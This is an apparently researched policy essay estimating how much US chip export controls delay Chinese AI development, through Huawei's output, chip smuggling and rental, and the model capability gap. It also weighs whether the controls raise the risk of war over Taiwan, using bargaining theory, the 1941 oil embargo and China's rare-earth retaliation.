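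The processors are a problem too. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation. Huawei tries to compensate by wiring thousands of chips into one system, which is where it competes best. But its software is years behind Nvidia's, so customers get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

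Epoch also tried assumptions that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Under a very optimistic forecast of growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia makes now. Measuring output by memory speed instead of calculation speed raises Huawei's share, but only to about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

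These forecasts depend on factories that do not exist yet, and Chinese companies have beaten such forecasts before. But the gap is so wide that Huawei would still be far behind even if Epoch were wrong by a factor of three.

### Smuggled chips

China gets much of the rest through smuggling. The best-known early estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

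CNAS reached its estimate by simulating two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and in the other, front companies posing as cloud providers buy in bulk. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though sellers may well exaggerate.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and finds more smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch added up the smuggling documented in indictments and press investigations, which comes to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It then made a second estimate from the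 number of Chinese sellers and how much each one sells. The range is wide mainly because investigators might be catching anything from 10% to 80% of the trade.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents lies between those of CNAS and Epoch. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS model.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote on 4 December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They compared the chips that leave the factories with the chips installed in data centres outside China, and treated most of the difference as diverted.

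The number of chips that a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each chip uses. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and about 14.3 for one with eight B200s, or 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip before cooling. A smuggling case gives a similar figure. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro over servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in that case, so each would have needed at least 1.25 kilowatts.

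If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to 1 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million", but that allows only one kilowatt per chip, which is too little for a recent model. If the mix of old and new chips resembles that in the Supermicro case, the total would be 1.3 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. This is two to three times Epoch's median, though the SemiAnalysis figure is a year newer and probably includes many chips that arrived in 2026.

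Most of the data behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure is private, and SemiAnalysis sells it. The article refers readers to the firm's paid chip model for details, so the firm gains from a striking headline.

The public part of the evidence is weaker but still substantial. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped next. Such mismatches are common, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia now cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues trace at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At the Supermicro price of about $31,000 a chip, that is enough for about 350,000 chips, between a third and a half of the headline figure.

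Smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute and, by Epoch's median estimate, about 3% of the world's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is close to fair for the world's compute, but not for China's.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. This was generally legal until November 2026, and none of the smuggling estimates include it. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. By comparison, Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China under the new licences.

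The line between renting and smuggling is not always clear. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, China has almost twice as much compute as the figures for legally acquired chips show, and the controls have held it back less than those figures suggest. The new rule on remote access may change that. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they point out that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United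 States and use it from China.

### The gap between the best models

In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the best publicly available American models. DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests explains the difference. On a well-known set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a set of abstract puzzles that developers cannot see in advance, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it fixed its list of tests beforehand and included some that developers cannot train for, although as an American agency it is not a neutral judge.

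Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The estimate depends on the method, because capability jumps when a new model comes out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a trend line through all the American models, and that each comparison gives a different number of months.

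Other analysts measure the gap in test scores and see it closing fast. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Percentage gaps shrink automatically when both sides approach the top of a test, so they are a poor measure of how far apart the models are on harder work.

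Hacking is such a case, and it is also the military use most sensitive to chips. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, so it could already be dangerous to a small, badly defended organisation.

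The gap in months between American and Chinese models has not clearly grown so far, as it should have if the controls were holding China back more each year. Smuggled and rented chips may have made up for those the controls blocked. Chinese developers may also have kept up by copying American models, in which case the gap would understate their shortage of chips.

### Two readings of DeepSeek

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The Asia Society reports that after releasing its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, Zhipu had to limit daily new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of the previous number. Developers have reasons to claim a shortage, since it excuses a weak model and helps win state support, and American companies run short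 of chips too. But Zhipu's shortage is believable because turning away paying customers is expensive.

Both sides cite DeepSeek. Critics of the controls say its R1 model proved the policy futile, because it rivalled the best American systems and cost far less to train. DW describes how Chinese firms, cut off from the best chips, focused on open models built on "good enough" technology. Some critics go further and say Chinese engineers learned to be efficient because of the chip shortage.

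Supporters reply that DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, so its success showed a gap in the 2022 rule that the government has since closed. DeepSeek's attempt to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips helps their case. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly argues that DeepSeek "may have tilted the board" but left China short of compute.

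The record since R1 favours supporters of the controls on the narrow point that the shortage is real and holds back China's AI, but it does not show that the effect is large. DeepSeek lost time over R2, but V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. An efficient company can stay within a year of much richer rivals, as DeepSeek has now done twice.

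### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The Asia Society has published both sides of this dispute. Triolo argues that the controls led China to rapidly replace foreign technology with its own by pushing its government and companies to invest together, and that some Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China. He also complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before October 2022, and that officials still cannot say what the controls have slowed down or what the United States has gained.

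The reply, also from the Asia Society, is that China had been spending heavily on chips since 2014, and that the controls lowered the quality of the chips Chinese firms could use. It cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that its share of working chips is about a third of TSMC's. On this view, the controls were meant to force Chinese developers onto worse hardware during the years of fastest growth.

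Triolo is right about market share. By the end of 2025, Huawei had passed Nvidia as the main source of compute in China. It expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Huawei can dominate the Chinese market while China as a whole has less compute, and the production figures suggest this has happened. Huawei's growth has fallen far short of replacing the Nvidia chips that China might have bought.

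The controls could still help China's AI later. Chinese developers forced to use Huawei's chips find bugs and help fix them, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could therefore improve faster than its hardware. A ban on chips alone would give Huawei a captive market and the means to serve it. The limits on chipmaking tools and memory keep Huawei from taking full advantage of that market, so Triolo's argument becomes much stronger if those limits fail.

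### If algorithms matter more than compute

Chip controls can hold back China's AI only to the extent that its progress depends on chips. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic supports the controls, so it had no reason to understate the importance of compute.

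China has enough chips to reach that number. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 33,000 of them could finish such a run in three months. China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. No plausible export control would stop a determined Chinese government from gathering 2% of them for one model.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A final training run accounts for only a small part of developers' need for chips. The controls are therefore better at limiting how many experiments Chinese developers run and how many people or agents use their models than at preventing them from building any particular model.

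Faster algorithms also shorten the delay that a given shortage causes. Suppose China has k times less compute than it would have had, and the capability that developers can reach grows as if their compute were multiplied by g each year. China then reaches any given level later by

**delay in years = ln k / ln g**

Nvidia's output of compute should roughly double each year to 2028. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 12.

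| China's compute | Delay if only chips improve (g = 2) | Delay if algorithms improve too (g = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what it would have been | 12 months | 3 months |
| A third | 19 months | 5 months |
| A fifth | 28 months | 8 months |
| A twelfth | 43 months | 12 months |

The last column assumes that both countries get each new algorithm at the same time. If China had to find every algorithm through its own experiments, it would find fewer, and the delay would grow each year. In practice, researchers publish and change jobs, and developers study or copy one another's models, so ideas spread between the two countries fairly quickly.

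A short delay can still matter when progress is fast. A country with a third of the compute can run about a third as many AI agents, however good its algorithms are, and in a cyber campaign the number of agents may matter as much as their quality.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies ran similar controls from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which aimed to keep weapons and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM also restricted China, more tightly than the Soviet Union until Britain abandoned the stricter list in 1957. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and any member could block a decision.

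The Soviet Union did fall far behind in computing. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 mainframes, and the Soviet versions came out about seven years after the originals. Smuggling and theft then helped narrow the gap. In a 1985 report on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, the CIA judged that illegally obtained equipment had helped to cut the Western lead in microelectronics roughly in half, from ten years or more in the mid-1970s.

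Scholars disagree about how much of the lag COCOM caused. Seymour Goodman, who studied Soviet computing in the 1970s, stressed problems inside the Soviet system, such as factories that had little reason to provide software or repairs. Controls could not have caused those problems, which might have persisted even under free trade. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno found that COCOM worked best when its members agreed on a short list of goods with clear military uses, and worst when Washington wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that export controls were costing the American economy about $9 billion a year.

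It is hard to judge the effect of even one illicit sale. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet navy machines for milling submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. It has competing private companies, a large pool of engineers and a huge market at home, and it can download a new algorithm the day someone publishes it. But AI chips age quickly, so a smuggler has to bring in new ones every few years to keep a developer competitive, whereas a stolen milling machine could make propellers for decades. COCOM's record suggests that controls can prolong a lag where the target's own industry is weak, and that leaks can undo much of the effect.

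### How long a delay

Huawei's output in 2026 gives China about 880,000 new H100-equivalents. If smuggled and rented chips nearly double that, as Grunewald's share implies, China is adding about 1.7 million. In a free market, it might have bought 10 to 20% of Nvidia's output, or 2.3 to 4.6 million, and Huawei might have sold half as many chips as it does now. China would then be adding 1.6 to 3 times as much compute as it is now. As a rough estimate using the formula above, the controls are delaying Chinese developers by about two to five months.

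The true figure could be lower. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so the controls don't cause all of today's shortage, and copying American models also makes up for missing chips. The figure could also be higher, because Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, fewer experiments mean fewer discoveries, and China would be making more of its own chips without the limits on chipmaking tools.

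The controls have delayed China's AI by at most roughly the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which is seven or eight months. The delay would be that long if China would have been level without the controls. Any estimate from almost nothing up to that is defensible, and four months is a reasonable middle.

Stopping the smuggling and renting would slow China's AI more than lowering the legal limits further. If China had only Huawei's chips, it would have a sixth to a third of the new compute it would have in a free market, and the delay would rise to between five and nine months. That is still short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. To produce a 12-month delay through chips alone, the controls would have to cut China's compute to a twelfth of what it would otherwise be.

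## Whether the controls could make war more likely

Supporters of the controls want to delay China by much more than the few months the controls probably do now. A longer delay might make an attack on Taiwan less likely to succeed, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that their position will only get worse. That belief would give them a reason to fight early, even if nobody were threatening them.

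### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace later

Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that because war is destructive, two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting. They may still fight if one of them is getting stronger, because it can't bind itself to keep today's settlement once it could demand a better one, and no court or police force will enforce its promise. The weakening state may anticipate this and attack while its chances are still good.

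In Fearon's account, the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth proposing. Similarly, China's leaders might fear that a United States made much stronger by a lead in AI would support a Taiwanese declaration of independence, and that China could do nothing about it.

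Under the earlier inequality, a state attacks if pV − C is greater than S. Suppose again that the prize, V, is worth 100 and the cost of war, C, is 40.

| Situation | Chance of winning (p) | Value of attacking now | Value of peace (S) | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to keep its position | 0.45 | 5 | 10 | Stays at peace |
| Expects to fall behind | 0.45 | 5 | 0 | Attacks |
| Expects to fall behind, but faces stronger defences | 0.35 | −5 | 0 | Stays at peace |

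In the second row, the state attacks because it expects less from peace, although the military situation has not changed. In the third row, conventional defences remove the incentive to attack that the technology lead created. The United States could therefore pursue a lead in AI and still deter an attack, provided that Taiwan also got enough mines, missiles and shelters to lower China's chance of winning below 0.40.

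Defences cannot make up for an unlimited lead. In the earlier example of a strategic monopoly, peace was worth −25 to China. China would then attack if its chance of winning were above 0.15, and few defences could reduce its chance to that level.

The defences also have to arrive in time. If China expects to fall behind in 2030 and Taiwan's new missiles are due in 2032, the missiles do nothing to prevent an attack before 2030 and give China another reason to attack early.

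### How large a shift it takes

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far the balance of power has to move before a weakening state would rather fight. Suppose war would destroy a fraction d of everything in dispute, and waiting would reduce the state's chance of winning by Δ. If both sides care a great deal about the future, the weakening state attacks when

**Δ(1 − d) > d**

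If war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, China's chance of winning has to shift by more than 11 percentage points to cause a preventive war. The threshold rises to 25 points if war would destroy 20%, and to 67 points if it would destroy 40%. The earlier guess was that the controls reduce China's chance of winning by 3 points. By this formula, that shift would cause a preventive war only if the war destroyed less than 3% of what was at stake, and a war over Taiwan would destroy far more.

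Powell's condition for war is hard to meet partly because he assumes a fairly generous peace, in which the stronger side later takes only what it could have won by fighting. A state that expects harsher terms would fight over a smaller shift in power. Still, under his model, controls as leaky as today's seem unlikely to start a war by themselves.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. When power shifts slowly, states can adjust their bargain a little at a time, but a large and sudden shift leaves no bargain that both sides will keep. A complete cut-off of chips and chipmaking tools would therefore be more dangerous than slow tightening, and a sudden breakthrough in AI would be more dangerous still. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to such a breakthrough. According to the essay, a country that builds superintelligence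 alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others. No treaty could then restrain it, so its rivals might attack before that happens, even if they would have accepted a binding promise to share the benefits. The threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* are based on the same fear.

All of this assumes that China sees itself as weakening. In January 2021 Xi Jinping told officials that time and momentum were on China's side, and a leader who believes that has reason to wait. The American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's power is close to its peak, because its population is ageing and its growth is slowing, and that this makes the 2020s especially dangerous. If they are right, China already has other reasons to fear decline, and the controls add to that fear.

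Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that stronger states try to constrain weaker ones whose economic growth threatens them, and that the weaker state may prefer war to accepting the constraint. They expect the risk of war to be greatest when few institutions restrain the stronger state and the weaker one has only a small sphere of influence. China has a far larger economic reach than the challengers of the 1930s did, so it can better tolerate American limits.

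Preventive motives have played a large part in starting wars but have seldom been the only cause. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth alone caused the First World War, because German leaders apparently hoped at first that Russia would back down, though the fear made them more willing to risk war.

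### Trade that leaders expect to have

The political scientist Dale Copeland connects preventive war to trade. Liberals say that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it, while realists say that relying on foreign goods makes a state vulnerable, so it may try to seize what it needs. According to Jack Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, they have good reason to stay at peace, but if they expect to lose it, they may go to war even while their state is still trading.

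To put Copeland's argument into numbers, suppose a heavily dependent state gains 10 from open trade and would lose 20 if that trade were cut off, because factories built around imports would stand idle. For a lightly dependent state, the figures are 2 and 4. The table shows what trade contributes to the value of peace.

| Chance that trade continues | Heavily dependent state | Lightly dependent state |
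|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |
| 20% | −14 | −2.8 |

Dependence makes peace less attractive when leaders don't trust their suppliers, which is a serious difficulty for the plan to deter China by keeping it dependent on American chips. For the plan to work, Beijing must believe both that war would bring a cut-off and that the chips will keep coming if it stays at peace. If it expects a cut-off whatever it does, getting it "addicted" raises the risk of war. China's drive for self-sufficiency weakens the threat of a wartime embargo, but it also gives China less reason to fear a peacetime one.

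The theory is hard to test because expectations about trade are difficult to separate from plans for war. A government that intends to conquer its neighbours has good reason to expect embargoes, so its pessimism about trade may result from its plans rather than cause them. This is partly why historians disagree about the most important case, the 1941 oil embargo on Japan.

### The oil embargo of 1941

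Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and depended on American oil to do it. The United States supplied 80% of Japan's oil imports by 1941, according to an account quoted in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) reports that in the 1930s Japan got 50% of its crude oil from the United States and another 25% from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

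The United States restricted its exports in steps:

- **1939–1940:** Washington discouraged sales of materials for aircraft, then restricted aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. In September 1940, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it stopped exports of all iron and steel scrap.
- **July 1941:** Japan occupied southern Indochina, which gave it bases within reach of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch soon did the same.
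- **August 1941:** On paper, Japan could still apply to buy some grades of oil. In practice, American officials would not release the money to pay for it, and the oil stopped.
- **September–December 1941:** On 6 September Japan's leaders resolved to be ready for war by late October if diplomacy failed. On 26 November Washington proposed terms that included a full withdrawal from China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and invaded Southeast Asia at the same time.

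Japan's naval chief, Osami Nagano, told the emperor at the end of July that the oil reserves would last two years, or eighteen months if war broke out. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. Each month of negotiation therefore reduced what Japan could do if the talks failed.

Japan faced a second deadline. In 1940 Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the US Navy. Japanese planners thought their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941 and would fall to about 30% by 1944. The new ships would eventually have made a Japanese attack hopeless, but the US announced this preparedness years before the ships were ready, which gave Japan another reason to strike in 1941.

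Historians dispute whether Roosevelt meant to cut off Japan's oil completely. Jonathan Utley has argued that Roosevelt wanted a flexible freeze, which officials led by Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, turned into a total embargo. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a long American effort to manage Japan's economic weaknesses.

They also disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. Japan already wanted to control Southeast Asia, as it showed by occupying southern Indochina before the oil stopped. But the navy had been wary of fighting the United States, and the shrinking reserves gave supporters of war a deadline. The embargo probably affected when Japan attacked more than whether it wanted an empire. Continuing to sell the oil would also have done harm, because it would have fuelled a war of conquest.

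### How chips differ from oil

Export controls on chips resemble the oil embargo on Japan in some ways that should worry their supporters. In both cases, a rising Asian power relied on a few foreign suppliers for something its economy and armed forces wanted, and the United States tightened the limits step by step. Japan could not replace American oil quickly, just as China cannot yet replace the best American chips. If AI helps build better AI, a shortage of chips may also leave China further behind each year.

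The differences are larger.

| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | AI chips for China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens when supplies stop** | The navy runs out of fuel within two years | Installed chips keep working for years |
| **Extent of the cut-off** | Nearly total | Partial: China still buys ordinary chips, and smuggles or rents many advanced ones |
| **Domestic supply** | Very little | Growing, though well behind |
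| **Effect on the armed forces** | Stops ships and aircraft | Slows some improvements |
| **Value of conquest** | Captured wells still produce oil | Captured factories would soon stop |
| **Means of economic retaliation** | Few, since Japan sold America mainly silk | Strong, especially in minerals |
| **How to end the restrictions** | Withdraw from China and Indochina | The rules offer no way |

In most rows, China has less reason to fight than Japan had. Above all, it faces no deadline like Nagano's eighteen months. Chinese leaders can wait to see whether Huawei's factories improve, and so far they have even turned away chips that Washington was willing to license.

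The last row is less reassuring. Japan knew what the Americans wanted, though it found their terms intolerable. Washington has not told China what terms it would have to meet, so China's leaders have no reason to expect better treatment in return for good behaviour.

### Whether the factories are a prize

The controls might seem to give China a reason to take TSMC's factories, because they keep TSMC from making AI chips for Chinese customers. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese think tank with government ties, said that China would have to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. That statement matches Copeland's mechanism almost exactly, although Chen spoke months before the first broad controls and was not setting policy.

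Seizing the factories would not solve China's problem because, as Pottinger argued, they would hardly run without foreign supplies. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that the international production network behind TSMC protects Taiwan better than the company's own importance, its "silicon shield", and that trade deters war only when it involves goods no other supplier can provide. Russia could sell its oil and gas elsewhere after 2022, but buyers of extreme ultraviolet machines have no other supplier to turn to. China already cannot buy those machines, however, so the threat of withholding them can deter it only indirectly, through the chips that other countries make with them.

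Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours restraint, likewise calls the chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, by Sherry Hsiao, reports that Chinese regulators have been considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips. A government planning to capture TSMC would be unlikely to prepare its AI industry to do without it. Hsiao also notes that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before chips mattered, and that Xi has tied his personal legacy to unification.

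The damage war would do to the factories therefore largely removes China's motive to capture them, but China might still gain from their destruction. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reported that TSMC made 92% of the most advanced chips that American companies designed. Production in Arizona has since only partly reduced American dependence on Taiwan. If Taiwan's factories stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its lead over Huawei in new compute. Tighter controls strengthen this motive, because the less China gets from TSMC, the less it has to lose if the factories are destroyed.

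An attack on TSMC's factories in Taiwan would slow American AI development only gradually, and it would hurt China too. The United States would keep the chips it has already installed, several times as many as China has. China would lose new supplies of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, which TSMC also makes, along with the processors for many of its phones and computers. There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders see the factories as a target for the sake of slowing American AI. But if they came to believe that the next few years of AI development would settle the balance of power, they might decide that halting American progress was worth these losses.

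### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials describe the controls as an effort to hold their country down. In March 2023, five months after the first broad controls, Xi said Western countries led by the United States were pursuing the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. American leaders had usually described the controls as narrow measures to protect national security.

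The official language has changed little since. After the United States announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted. The mention of development is significant because a 2011 government white paper listed the conditions for sustainable economic development among China's core interests, together with national reunification.

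Neither statement in November threatened force or mentioned Taiwan. Both left room for talks, and the commerce ministry said it hoped to settle differences through consultation. The ministry had responded similarly in October, after Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It protested, then urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

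Some Chinese scholars expected this rivalry before the chip controls began. In 2019 Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University predicted an "uneasy peace" in which nuclear weapons would keep the two powers from fighting directly while they competed over technology and markets. Hu (2021), then a doctoral student at Peking University, reviewed Copeland's theory at length in a Chinese journal of strategy, including its idea of a "trade–security dilemma", a commercial counterpart to the security dilemma.

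Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. Chinese officials would condemn the controls whether they felt desperate or merely annoyed, because complaints might win concessions. China's actions are better evidence, and its main response has been to restrict its own exports.

### Retaliation with minerals

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90%. Some are used in small amounts in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and night-vision equipment. Since 2023 it has often restricted exports of these materials soon after a Western trade measure.

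| Date in force or announced | Chinese measure | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools |
| December 2023 | Wider licensing of graphite | The US chip rule of October 2023 |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New US limits on chipmaking tools and memory, one day earlier |
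| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | New US tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain Chinese ones | A US rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries |

The export licences that China began requiring for rare earths in April 2025 did the most damage. In May, its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week. The October measures went further because they applied to goods made outside China, much as America's foreign direct product rule does for chips.

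Triolo argues that the chip controls pushed Beijing into building a serious export licensing system, which it had been working on since 2022, and that this system will constrain American policy towards China for a decade. The timing of China's restrictions on gallium, germanium and graphite fits his argument. But China introduced the rare-earth licences in response to tariffs, and might have done so without any limits on chips.

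Retaliation could also weaken deterrence directly. Triolo says that every American missile guidance system contains rare-earth magnets, that China will probably never license them for American military use, and that other sources are years away. In the war game by Cancian and his colleagues, Taiwan's defence depended on sinking the Chinese fleet quickly from long range. If a magnet shortage left the United States with fewer missiles and raised China's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, that would cancel the 3-point reduction the chip controls might have achieved. Both figures are guesses, but an assessment that includes the military benefits of the controls should also include this harm.

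The two governments have suspended part of the contest. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China then paused the October measures for a year and also paused its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause never covered the April 2025 licences, which remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These licences cover dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for high-performance magnets.

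China passed up an obvious chance to end the truce after the remote-access rule came out. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, it extended the other pause, which suspends restrictions on critical mineral exports to the US, to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Trump and Xi had met the week before and planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026). Just before the rule came out, Ryan Hass of Brookings had said that the Chinese wanted to prolong "this fragile stability" for as long as they could (The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026).

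The two-month extensions are some of the best available evidence against an imminent preventive war, because a government that thought its time was running out would have little use for them. Mineral controls also give Beijing a way to retaliate without fighting, which Japan lacked in 1941. But the short extensions leave the threat in place, and Beijing may be using the time to prepare for a harsher contest.

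### Four years without an attack

Supporters of the controls can reply that China has not attacked Taiwan since the controls began in October 2022, despite repeated warnings that the policy was provocative. This shows that the controls do not lead quickly and inevitably to war, but few critics said they would.

The reply proves little else because a war over Taiwan was unlikely in any given year. Suppose the yearly chance of war was 2% without the controls and 4% with them. The chance of four years of peace would then have been 92% without the controls and 85% with them. After those four years, someone who had thought the controls equally likely to double the risk or leave it unchanged should put the odds at 52 to 48 in favour of no change. The odds would reach ten to one only after more than a century of peace.

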